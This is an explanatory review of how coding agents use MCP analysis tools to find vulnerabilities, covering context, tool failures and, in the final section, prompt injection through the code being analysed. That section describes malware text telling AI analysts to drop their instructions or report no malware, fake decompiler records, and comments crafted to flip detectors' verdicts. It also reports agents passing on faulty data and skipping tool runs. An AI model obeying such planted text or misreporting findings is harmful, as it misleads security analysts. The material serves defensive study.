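The MCP agents failed mostly because the servers lacked tools for many of the tasks. Bechard and colleagues attribute this to the particular servers, not the protocol. A single general-purpose tool closed most of the gap, which supports their explanation.

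The evidence on whether structured tools help small models is mixed. In the study by Xu and colleagues, adding a few structured search and editing tools to a shell raised the estimated chance that Qwen3Coder-30B would succeed nine times out of nine from 2.0% to 9.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only three points and used more tokens. These were not MCP tools, but they share the fixed arguments that are supposed to help weak models. But in Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model completed the GitHub task most cheaply with only a shell.

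None of these experiments involved an analyser or a debugger. It makes sense to run these tools as servers because an analyser holds a parsed project between calls and a debugger holds a paused program. Whether an MCP server limits an agent's permissions depends on the agent. A coding agent that runs tests already has a shell, so adding a server does not restrict it. An agent that only audits code can work without a shell, and then it can do only what the server's tools allow.

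## How much does better context help, and which models does it help?

Adding information about a program's structure to the prompt can help weaker models find more vulnerabilities, but it helps strong ones much less. The main evidence is an October 2026 experiment in which a better prompt and a call graph together raised a small model's score by 86% and the strongest model's by 2%. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the call graph. In other 2026 studies, extra code made some models less accurate.

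### A codebase with undisclosed flaws

Most tests of vulnerability-finding agents use flaws that are already public, so descriptions of those flaws may be in a model's training data. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, instead scanned a production codebase whose flaws were not public at the time. They call it Conduit and withhold its real name because some of the flaws remain unpatched. Conduit is a TypeScript gateway that passes requests from applications to language-model providers. Its source code is public, so the code may still be in the models' training data.

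The scanner was DeepSec, an open-source tool from Vercel Labs, which works in three stages:

1. In the scan stage, simple text patterns pick out files that look risky, here about 150.
2. In the process stage, an agent examines these files in batches and reports each flaw with a severity.
3. In the revalidate stage, the same model checks its reports in a separate session and drops those it no longer believes.

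Galea Curmi and Wilde then merged reports that had the same root cause. A model from a different family reviewed each new finding, which counted only if a working exploit or reproduction confirmed it. In the 24 runs that the researchers audited, the models' own filter discarded 455 genuine findings and kept 3,979.

The main score, severity-weighted yield, adds up five points for each critical flaw a run finds, four for each high, three for each medium and two for each low. The severities come from the models' reports, and feedback from maintainers suggests that they are usually too high.

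### Two prompts and six kinds of context

Only the process stage varied. The minimal prompt is a few sentences of instructions to find vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt adds a severity scale, a table of about 27 vulnerability types, and advice on avoiding false alarms. The other six conditions each add a block of context to the engineered prompt. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs.

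| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Composer 2.5 | GLM-5.1 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 80.0 | 72.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Engineered prompt | 86.5 | 91.5 | 71.5 | 21.0 |
| + call graph and hints, from CodeQL | 80.0 | 87.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 |
| + call graph and hints, from Trailmark | 91.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
| + small graph and a query tool | 77.5 | 71.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| + hints only | 86.0 | 67.0 | 35.5 | 18.0 |
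| + project documents and configuration | 84.0 | 69.0 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
| + Trailmark graph, hints and documents | 83.5 | 77.5 | 32.0 | 22.5 |

The hints list attacker-controlled inputs, dangerous calls, data flows within one request handler, and checks that act as guards. Trailmark is a code-graph library from Trail of Bits.

Galea Curmi and Wilde chose the CodeQL condition in advance as their main one. Their headline result compares it with the minimal prompt, so both the prompt and the context differ between the two conditions. The last two columns show the effect of each change separately, in counts of flaws.

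| Model | Severity-weighted yield | Flaws gained from the engineered prompt | Flaws gained from adding the CodeQL graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 54 → 100.5 (+86%) | +8.0 | +4.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 → 160.5 (+36%) | +41.0 | −29.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | 258.5 → 309 (+20%) | +19.0 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 305.5 → 311.5 (+2%) | +6.5 | −6.5 |

On this reading, the graph helped only Gemma and made GLM's results much worse. But the engineered-prompt runs come from a separate benchmark, and their costs look odd. With GLM, a run with the engineered prompt alone cost $70.80, while the six conditions that add text to that prompt cost between $13.00 and $24.10. With Composer, the prompt alone cost $19.90, and the other conditions cost at most $6.80. Adding context should not cut the cost of a run by about two thirds, so the GLM and Composer runs in the benchmark probably differed in some other way, such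 as how long the agent kept working.

The condition with project documents is a better control for these two models because it uses the same engineered prompt and belongs to the same experiment. With the CodeQL graph, Composer found 18 more flaws than with the documents, GLM found 10.5 more and Gemma found 8 more, while GPT-5.5 found 4 fewer. These figures are also rough, because the documents may have had an effect of their own, but they fit the claim that program structure helps the weaker models more than GPT-5.5.

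The runs also varied a lot. Here is the difference between the CodeQL condition and the minimal prompt in each run:

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +10 | +15 |
| GLM-5.1 | −7 | +30 |
| Composer 2.5 | +16 | +13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −10 | +10 |

GLM's whole gain comes from the second run. Gemma and Composer improved in both runs, which makes their gains the most believable results in the experiment.

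### Context in advance or on demand

An agent can receive a call graph as text in its prompt, or it can receive a small part of the graph and a tool for querying the rest. For the dash-drawing program, the two versions would look roughly like this:

```
Written into the prompt:
  main -> line_width -> atoi
  main -> fill -> memset
  attacker input: argv, line 16
  dangerous call: memset, line 11
  check: if (n < 0), line 7

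Small graph and a tool:
  main -> fill
  graph-query: returns callers, callees or paths for a function
```

In the second design, which resembles an MCP analysis server, the agent fetches only what it needs. With every model, it found fewer flaws than the design that put the full Trailmark graph in the prompt, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.5 (77.5 against 91). With the three weaker models, though, a smaller share of its reports were false. Compared with the minimal prompt, it found 4.5 more flaws with GLM and 4 more with Gemma, but 1.5 fewer with Composer and 2.5 fewer with GPT-5.5.

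The logs help explain the result. Gemma called the query tool in only 6 of 64 batches, so it was mostly working from the small graph. GLM called it in 55 of 70, but mainly to get broad summaries. Composer's logs do not show whether it used the tool. GPT-5.5 used it in all 70 batches, 259 times in total, and still did worse than with the graph in its prompt. A plausible but untested explanation is that an agent using the tool has to choose which connections to look up, and may miss some that a written list would have shown it.

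Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, had found an advantage for fetching context on demand. Their benchmark, JITVUL, has 879 real functions, each in a vulnerable and a patched version. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly. The researchers compared three setups. In the first, the model saw only the function. In the second, the prompt also contained the five callers and callees whose text was most similar to it. In the third, an agent could list callers, list callees and fetch a function's definition. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored as follows:

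| Prompt | Function alone | Related functions in the prompt | Tools on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| "Step by step" instruction | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| The same, with worked examples | 17.6% | 18.8% | 18.9% |

With the basic prompt, the tools appear to help a lot, but adding an instruction to reason step by step closes most of the gap. With that instruction, the weaker GPT-4o-mini still benefited more clearly from the tools, scoring 16.8% with them and 4.9% without. All of these scores are poor, given that random guessing on each version would label 25% of the pairs correctly. The models mostly failed by calling both versions vulnerable. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, often could not produce tool calls in the required format, and its answer defaulted to "not vulnerable".

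The two experiments supplied different context in advance. JITVUL's prompts contained whole functions, chosen because their text looked similar, and without the tools the model could see nothing else. Galea Curmi and Wilde supplied a short list of calls and inputs that an analyser had extracted, and their agents could open any file. Their result is more relevant to coding agents, which can normally read the whole project. It suggests giving the agent a short structural summary at the start, even if a query tool is also available.

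### CodeQL and Trailmark

The same experiment also tested whether a more complete graph is better. Over 32 matched batches, the CodeQL version put 702 distinct facts into the prompts and the Trailmark version put in 280, with 214 appearing in both. CodeQL's facts covered 87.5% of the candidate files, compared with 69.4% for Trailmark's. The CodeQL block was also longer, at about 2,400 tokens per batch compared with 1,500.

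On average, Composer found 13.5 more flaws with the CodeQL graph than with Trailmark's, Gemma found 2.5 more and GLM 1.5 more, while GPT-5.5 found 11 fewer. A second comparison in the paper gives differences in the same directions but of different sizes (+12.5, +6.5, +4.0 and −7.5). Almost all of GPT-5.5's loss comes from one run, in which it found 78 flaws with CodeQL and 99 with Trailmark. In the other run, it found 82 and 83. GPT-5.5 therefore got no measurable benefit from two and a half times as many facts, but there is little evidence that they harmed it.

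Neither graph used taint analysis across the whole program. For CodeQL, the researchers extracted calls between functions and data flow within them, but did not track data flow globally because that takes a lot of computation. The experiment therefore did not measure what an agent would gain from complete source-to-sink paths like those that `find_taint_paths` returns.

### Cost, model choice and a second test

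Composer with the CodeQL graph found 87 flaws for $5.10 per run, and GPT-5.5 found 80 for $107.30. These costs rely partly on estimated prices and exclude the independent review and the exploits. Cost per confirmed flaw changed little when the CodeQL condition replaced the minimal prompt. It fell from $0.09 to $0.06 for Composer, rose from $0.44 to $0.57 for GLM and from $1.25 to $1.34 for GPT-5.5, and stayed below one cent for Gemma. Someone also has to check the false reports, whose share rose from 13.3% to 29.4% with GLM, fell from 10.0% to 5.3% with GPT-5.5, and hardly changed with Composer and Gemma.

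Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the context. The separate benchmark tested 24 configurations, all with the engineered prompt and no added context. In the same harness, GLM-5.3 found 121 flaws per run and GLM-5.1 found 71.5, with GLM-5.3 costing slightly less per flaw. Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters found 96, while Gemma, which is slightly larger, found 21. No single model found all 265 security flaws that the benchmark uncovered. Two runs of GLM-5.3 together found 160, and 38 were each found by only one model.

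The researchers also tried the CodeQL condition on 21 files from C and C++ projects in CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. The agent received the right file but no description of the flaw.

| Model | Base harness | With the CodeQL graph |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 17 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

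All four models improved, but by only one or two files each, and Gemma gained no more than GPT-5.5. These flaws are also public, so the models' training data may have included them.

### Why smaller models gain more

Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that strong models already work out the program's structure. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, tested a similar idea on a different task, in which models had to name the functions to change for 500 issues in Python projects. Nine open-weight models attempted each issue five times, either with only text search and file reading or with added tools for similarity search and exploring a code graph. In a placebo version, the same tools returned random functions from the project.

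The placebo did not clearly help any model and made two small ones worse, so the gains came from the information rather than from having more tools. Larger models gained less. The table shows three models from the Qwen3 family. An attempt succeeds if the model's first ten answers include every function that needs to change.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with text search | Success with all tools | Text search showed the right code | Gain from a planted answer |
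|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 8.9% | 16.6% | 27% | +6.9 points |
| 4 billion | 11.4% | 21.4% | 37% | +16.4 points |
| 32 billion | 28.9% | 31.4% | 63% | +21.4 points |

For the last column, Bellam started each session with a search result that contained the correct functions among random ones, and compared this with a result that had only random ones. The largest model made the best use of the correct functions, although the tools had helped it least because it usually found the right code by text search anyway. The small models rarely found the right code by text search, but they also often ignored the correct functions when the search result included them. Better context can therefore make up for a small model's poor searching, but not for its failure to recognise the right code. On a larger set of 1,250 issues, the 4-billion-parameter model with every tool still scored 4.6 points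 below the 32-billion-parameter model with text search.

How well the harness supports search also matters. With a plain shell, the right code appeared in the 32-billion-parameter model's context less often, and adding the structural tools raised its success rate by 10.2 points.

Almost all of the benefit came from similarity search. Adding the graph tools produced a measurable further gain for only one of the nine models. This is some evidence against Lekssays's argument that similarity search misses the relationships that matter, but Lekssays was concerned with tracing data flow through a C program, which the test did not involve.

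### When added context hurts

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, asked four small commercial models whether a function was vulnerable, showing them first the function alone and then the function with its callers or callees. The added code roughly doubled the length of the C prompts and never produced a significant improvement. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 54.0% with callees, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 87.8% to 77.0% with callers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. However, every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The extra code may have made the two GPT models more likely to call a function safe, which could be an improvement when they check ordinary code.

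A test with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions avoids this problem. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adding callers, callees and global variables lowered the accuracy of two older code models, which could read only 1,024 tokens, by 0.5 to 3.2 points on all three datasets. The researchers then had a language model select the relevant context and trained a larger model to write out its reasoning about that context. This system reached 67.8% on the hardest dataset, compared with 55.2% for the best earlier method. The selected context did not help without the reasoning.

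Maps of the code can also lower an agent's score. In Sepidband and colleagues' comparison, the call map gave the lowest score of any setup on writing tests that reproduce a bug. With the map, the agent solved 18 tasks it had failed without one, but failed 29 it had solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. The researchers point out that the hard part is usually writing the right check, and a list of callers helps little with that.

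Many projects also include a file of standing instructions for agents, usually called `AGENTS.md`. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four agent-model pairs. Files written by a model lowered success by 0.5% and 2% on two benchmarks and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised success by 2.4%, which is within the range of chance. The agents followed the instructions and so explored and tested more, but this did not lead to more correct fixes.

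*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect from context files in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, but it covered only 17 tasks and could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 points. The agents mostly failed at designing the feature or connecting it to the existing code, and a file describing the project could not have supplied that skill.

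## How do tool calls and analysis results go wrong?

An agent with the right context can still misuse a tool or receive a wrong result. An error message does limited harm because the agent can see that something failed. Agents do much worse with wrong results that look normal, and for an analyser the hardest case is an empty list of findings.

A call can go wrong in four places. The examples use the taint query on the dash-drawing program:

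| Place | Example | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model's request | It asks about `memset:2`, the dash character, instead of `memset:3`, the length | An empty list |
| The server | The analysis runs out of memory or takes too long | An error, or no reply |
| The analyser | It cannot work out which function `draw(buf, width)` calls | An empty list |
| The model's reading | It mistakes the check `if (n < 0)` for a size limit | The correct path, which it dismisses as harmless |

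A wrong sink argument and an unresolved call produce identical output, so the agent cannot tell them apart from the result.

### Vague tool descriptions

The `memset:2` mistake is easy to make because the description of `find_taint_paths` gives the format as "function:argument number" without specifying whether to count from zero or one. The model has no access to the server's code, so it has to guess.

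In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. Three language models scored each description on its purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, parameters, length and examples. An average below three out of five on any of these counted as a defect, and 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one. The test is strict, since a missing example is enough to fail it, but 56% of the descriptions also failed to explain clearly what the tool does.

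One of their examples is a tool that fetches share prices. Its description mentioned a start and an end date but never defined them as arguments, so a model answering a question about one month could request several years of prices. Naming the two arguments and giving their date format fixed the problem.

Hasan and colleagues then had a model rewrite the descriptions and tested agents with both versions. The new descriptions raised the success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but increased the number of steps by 67% and made results worse in one case out of six. Leaving out the examples did no measurable harm. Server authors should probably fix specific ambiguities, such as how to count arguments, rather than expand every description.

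*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 10,831 servers, found that about 32% explained a parameter wrongly and 29% did not describe what a tool returns. When several servers did the same job, models picked the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A good description can therefore lead models to choose a server even if its analyser is poor.

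Clear, reasonable tools can also work worse together, a problem Microsoft calls "tool-space interference". For example, two analysers with different sink formats could confuse an agent connected to both.

### Servers that fail

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied how MCP servers fail in practice. They collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 open-source projects and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussions. Of these, 14,829 described a failure:

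| Failure | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 10,393 |
| Plausible but wrong output | 1,939 |
| No reply at all | 1,217 |
| Output in the wrong format | 584 |
| Late reply | 233 |
| Small mistake in the output | 202 |
| Unclear | 261 |

Bug reports favour failures that are easy to notice and reproduce, so plausible but wrong output is probably more common than the table suggests.

The researchers then injected faults in these proportions while agents worked on 25 tasks. The agents ran on the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, with a context window of only 16,000 tokens. Their average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Much of this loss was unavoidable, because 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent and no retry could fix them. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, but the estimate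 is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

The framework around the model affected what the agent did after a failure. In one framework, the agent usually switched to a different tool. In the other two, it more often answered without calling more tools than retried. Some agents never used the tools. In one run, an agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. That works for unit conversions, but an agent that answers a taint question without running the analyser is relying only on its own reading of the code.

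Many public servers are also poorly maintained. Of the internet-facing servers that *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed, 41.6% were gone about 72 hours later. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as abandoned or of low value. A local analyser won't disappear like this, but an abandoned wrapper may stop working when the analyser's interface changes.

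### Results that look normal

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, measured how agents react to silent faults. Their tool records an agent's run, replays it and changes a single tool response. The table shows the average number of scenarios, out of ten, that five agent setups handled correctly:

| Fault | Passed |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 |
| Server error | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 |
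| Renamed field | 10.0 |
| Out-of-date data | 5.0 |
| Contradictory data | 5.2 |
| Answer to a different question | 4.6 |
| Empty result without an error | 4.2 |

To pass the last test, an agent had to treat the empty result as missing information, not as proof that nothing exists. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed nine of ten scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed five, and GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B passed one each. Mazumder and Lia did not test the strongest current models, which may do better. They also wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves, with only ten of each type.

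In one scenario with out-of-date data, the task was to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five setups presented it as current, although the tool's response included the year. A taint result usually has no such label, so a model is even less likely to notice that the finding describes code from before the last edit.

Incomplete results can also lead to wrong edits. In Xu's rename experiment, an early version of the language-server setup missed a call site, and three-quarters of the renames failed.

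Nobody seems to have directly measured how often coding agents act on false warnings from a static analyser. The closest figure is from AgentCheck, where a judge model flagged agents for passing on faulty data in 46% to 58% of runs. Mazumder and Lia treat this as an upper bound because the judge may flag too many runs. Agents also dismiss real problems: in Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, the models discarded about 10% of the genuine flaws they had found.

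### What "no path found" can mean

An empty list from `find_taint_paths` has at least six possible causes, and a server could report which one applies:

| Cause | Example | Useful information to return |
|---|---|---|
| No flow exists | Line 18 reads `fill(buf, 8)` | Confirmation that none of the problems below occurred |
| Unresolved indirect call | Line 18 reads `draw(buf, width)` | The location of the call |
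| Search limit | The analyser examined 30 sources, and `argv` was the 31st | Sources examined and sources found |
| Stale index | The agent added a call to `fill` after the server parsed the project | Whether the parsed code still matches the files |
| Failed build | `line.c` did not compile, so the analyser skipped it | The skipped files |
| Wrong question | The model asked about `memset:2` | The code of the matched argument, here `'-'` |

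For the `draw` variant, the structured part of the response might look like this:

```json
{
  "paths": [],
  "verdict": "unknown",
  "sink_matched": "line.c:11, argument: size",
  "sources_examined": 1,
  "sources_found": 1,
  "files_skipped": [],
  "index_matches_files": true,
  "unresolved_calls": ["line.c:18: draw(buf, width)"],
  "next_step": "Find which functions draw can hold, or run the program with a large width."
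}
```

These suggested fields are not part of MCP, but the server already has most of the information they need. To detect a stale index, it can hash each file when it parses the project and check the hashes again before each query. It should return "no flow" only when every other check passes, and even then the answer is only as reliable as the analyser's model of the language.

A server that reported every unresolved call would return "unknown" for almost any large project, and agents would learn nothing from it. A more useful server would list only the unresolved calls that receive data from the chosen source. Here `width` comes from `argv` and goes into `draw`, so that call matters, while an unresolved call in the program's logging code probably doesn't.

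The value of an empty result depends on how many real flows the analyser misses. Let q be the probability, before the query, that a dangerous flow exists, and m the share of real flows that the analyser misses. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that a flow exists despite an empty result is:

```
P(flow | empty) = q × m / (q × m + 1 − q)
```

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the code contains an unsafe flow before the analyser runs. If the analyser misses 10% of such flows, an empty result lowers that chance to about 4%. If it misses 60%, the chance is still about 20%, which is too high to call the code safe.

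### Do small errors add up?

Coding agents regularly finish tasks that need dozens of tool calls, so the formula in a common argument against long chains of calls must leave something out. Narasimhan gives this argument. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a four-step task succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and a thirty-step task succeeds with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

What it omits is recovery. Suppose the agent notices a share d of its failed steps and retries each of those once. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of getting through one step becomes:

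```
p + (1 − p) × d × p
```

For four steps at p = 0.9, this gives:

| Share of failures noticed | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 100% | 96% |

This is also a simplification because it treats every attempt as independent. A retry will not fix a server that is permanently down, and a model that counts arguments from zero may well do so again on the next attempt. A silent error can also make the final answer wrong even when later steps work. If the agent accepts the empty result for `memset:2` and moves on to other files, its next three calls may all succeed without correcting the error.

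Narasimhan's own results don't fit a 90% success rate per step. The larger Qwen model averaged 4.8 steps per task, so at that rate it would have completed about 60% of tasks, but it completed 25%. If the steps were independent, a 25% completion rate would mean each step succeeded about 75% of the time.

### Benchmarks of MCP tool use

MCP-Universe, a 2025 benchmark, has 231 tasks in six areas, including finance and repository management. Programs check the results, and for some tasks they look up the correct answer during the test. Narasimhan reports that GPT-5 completed 43.72% of the tasks.

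*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor that has 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers with 220 tools. Each task gives the agent 6 to 37 tools, of which only 2 to 8 are necessary, and the prompt never names the tools. A judge model passes a final answer if it covers at least 75% of the facts on a list, so the agent can take any route to the answer.

The best of the 20 models in the paper, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, now lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. These scores are too close to rank the three models. An earlier leaderboard in Scale AI's *open sourcing mcp atlas* had Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.3% and GPT-4o at 7.2%. Part of the rise comes from rule changes in April 2026, when Scale AI changed the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced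 a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls.

Bandi and colleagues also had a model diagnose about 6,900 failures:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| No tool call | 10.5% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Malformed arguments | 6.9% |
| Mistakes in understanding, reasoning or stopping | 63.3% |

Newer models fail in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped too early in 42.8% of its failures, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5.5. However, 19.8% of GPT-5.5's failures came from combining correct information wrongly.

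The diagnosis has no category for a tool that returns a wrong answer, because the benchmark takes its correct answers from the tools' output. A high score therefore shows that a model can find tools and use their results, but not that it can spot an analyser's mistakes. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) found that giving six models automatic access to MCP tools lowered their accuracy by 9.5% on average, but models have improved a great deal since then.

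### Which remedies work?

Retries work well for temporary faults. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and it went from passing three of ten timeout scenarios to all ten. The injected timeout affected only one call, so a second attempt was certain to succeed. Most of the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment were permanent, so retrying them would only have wasted time. A taint query is safe to repeat because it changes nothing, unlike a debugger's `next`, which advances the program.

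The same agent gained less on silent faults. Checking the format of each response raised its passes on empty results from one in ten to four, and combining all the fixes raised them to seven. Its score on out-of-date data stayed at three or four with every fix. The unmodified agent's scores differed by up to three passes between two sets of runs, so only the larger gains are convincing.

Error messages could help more if they told the agent what to do next. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) notes that an ordinary MCP error result has no standard field for the error's cause, how long to wait before retrying or whether retrying is safe. Mehan triggered 21 failures on ten public servers. In three cases, the text described an error but the result had no error flag. The text identified a specific cause in 19 cases, but the typed fields never did.

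Mehan then asked two very small models to choose a response to each failure, with 105 decisions per model and type of message:

| Message | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 42 correct | 6 correct |
| With an added cause code | 39 | 5 |
| With a sentence stating the cause and the action | 105 | 30 |

An error code such as `invalid_argument` didn't help, but an instruction did. The last row mostly shows that the larger model could follow an instruction, and neither model had to carry out the repair. It is still sensible for an analysis server to include the next call in its error messages, as in "Unknown project: call `load_project` with the source directory", because "Unknown project" alone leaves the model to guess.

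Typed output is useful mainly because ordinary software can act on it. For example, if `index_matches_files` is false, the harness can parse the project again before the model sees the result.

An agent can also check a static finding by running the program. The reported path shows which input to try, and a crash under AddressSanitizer confirms the finding. Because a clean run covers only one input, the agent should try 16 and 17, the values on either side of the buffer's limit, as well as a very large number. If the code now contains `if (n > 16) n = 16;`, all three runs will finish cleanly, and the warning is false because the new line caps `n` at 16.

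## Can the code being analysed mislead or attack the agent?

Analysis tools often receive untrusted code, such as a new dependency, a stranger's pull request or suspected malware. If the code is hostile, text in it can mislead the model that reads it, and the code can do damage when the agent builds, tests or debugs it, or runs it to check a finding. In tests from 2025 and 2026, attack success rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the harness and where the text appeared. The defences with the strongest evidence limit what an agent can do or what it reads, while warnings in the prompt usually had little effect.

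### How the program's text reaches the model

Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that the model takes as an instruction. Analysis tools open the way to it because they copy text from the program into their results. Whoever wrote the dash-drawing program chose all of the following:

| Text | Where the agent sees it |
|---|---|
| A comment | Any tool that returns source code |
| The string `"drawing"` | The program's output, and a decompiler's listing |
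| The function name `fill` | Call graphs, taint paths and sanitizer reports |
| The contents of a variable | Debugger output and recorded traces |
| An error message | Test results and logs |

The analyser and its server can both work correctly and still deliver an attacker's words to the model.

### Compiled programs

A compiler drops comments but keeps the strings a program uses. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, hid text in a string in a small program that prints a greeting. The text imitated the record of an earlier decompiler call and described a different program. An agent that read the file through GhidraMCP reported that the program printed Fibonacci numbers. The researchers had tuned the text for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but it also misled the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Their test programs were tiny. Ghidra cuts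 off strings longer than 2,048 characters, which limits how elaborate a false description can be.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested stronger models in July 2026. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each analysed 20 small programs containing text that encouraged an unsafe action. The models proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases, and never for clean versions of the same programs. When the harness presented the program's text as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, the number fell to 15.

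Ordinary software outside the model then compared each proposed action with what the analyst had permitted. It refused all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests that really came from the analyst. This check needs a list of permitted actions, which is easier to write for a fixed task than for an open-ended investigation.

In a second experiment, with real output from Ghidra, angr and r2pipe, neither model proposed the unsafe action in any of 32 sessions. The rate of 35 out of 40 therefore does not apply to reverse-engineering agents in general.

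Santos-Grueiro also tested false evidence that contains no instructions. For example, a harmless program might contain a string that names a credential-stealing feature. Ghidra, r2pipe and angr all report the string, so the agent seems to have three confirmations. A rule that counted each report separately accepted the false claim in all 32 cases, while one that grouped reports by their origin in the file rejected all 32 and kept all 32 true claims. Adding more analysers therefore provides little extra evidence if they all repeat the same bytes.

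### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample called Skynet, which contained text telling an AI model to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the text. The sample looked like an unfinished prototype.

A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a working backdoor for Apple computers that the company links to North Korea. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about failures such as expired credentials and full disks, apparently intended to make an AI analyst give up. SentinelLABS did not report whether they work. It also mentioned leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware, which included a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

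This kind of attacker succeeds if the agent refuses to analyse the code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed hidden instructions found on GitHub, and Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. A refusal protects a project from a bad pull request, but it leaves malware unexamined. An automated malware pipeline should therefore pass refused or interrupted analyses to a person and never record them as clean.

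Filters that look for injected text have performed poorly against attackers who adapt. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) first tested a search of tool output for the markers that separate turns in a conversation. After the researchers changed the form of the markers, the search found none of 20 attacks, and 8 still worked on Qwen3-8B. A trained classifier caught all 20 in the list of a program's strings but flagged only 15 of 24 injected functions in the decompiler's output. When the researchers optimised the text to avoid the classifier, 13 of 20 attacks evaded it and also misled the model.

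### Comments in source code

Comments can change a model's verdict even if they contain no instructions. In *ALIBI*, by Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), an attacker adds a comment claiming that some code outside the visible function makes a real bug impossible. The attacker can query the vulnerability detector, read its explanation and revise the comment for up to five rounds. The paper tests four detectors on 125 functions with null-pointer bugs. The table shows how often the comments turned a correct "vulnerable" verdict into "safe", with and without two defences.

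| Detector and model | No defence | Prompt says to distrust comments | Separate first pass without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul, Qwen3-4B | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG, GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial, GPT-4o | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

These models are small or date from 2024, so stronger ones may resist the attack better. The attack also depended on feedback, since a fixed comment stating that the pointer was never null changed only 2.6% to 17.3% of verdicts.

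The separate first pass worked perfectly for VulnLLM-R but barely helped VulTrial, in which several agents debate each finding. The later agents could overturn the first verdict after reading the comment. In a third defence, another model removed comments whose claims it could not verify from the code. At most 2.8% of the attackers' comments got past this filter, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

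Comments containing invented analyser results were among the most persuasive, changing 70% to 74% of verdicts across the four detectors. An agent connected to the real analyser could run it and compare the results, though Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not test this. Deleting every comment would be simpler but would lose real information, such as the note in the dash-drawing project that `fill` relies on its caller to check the size.

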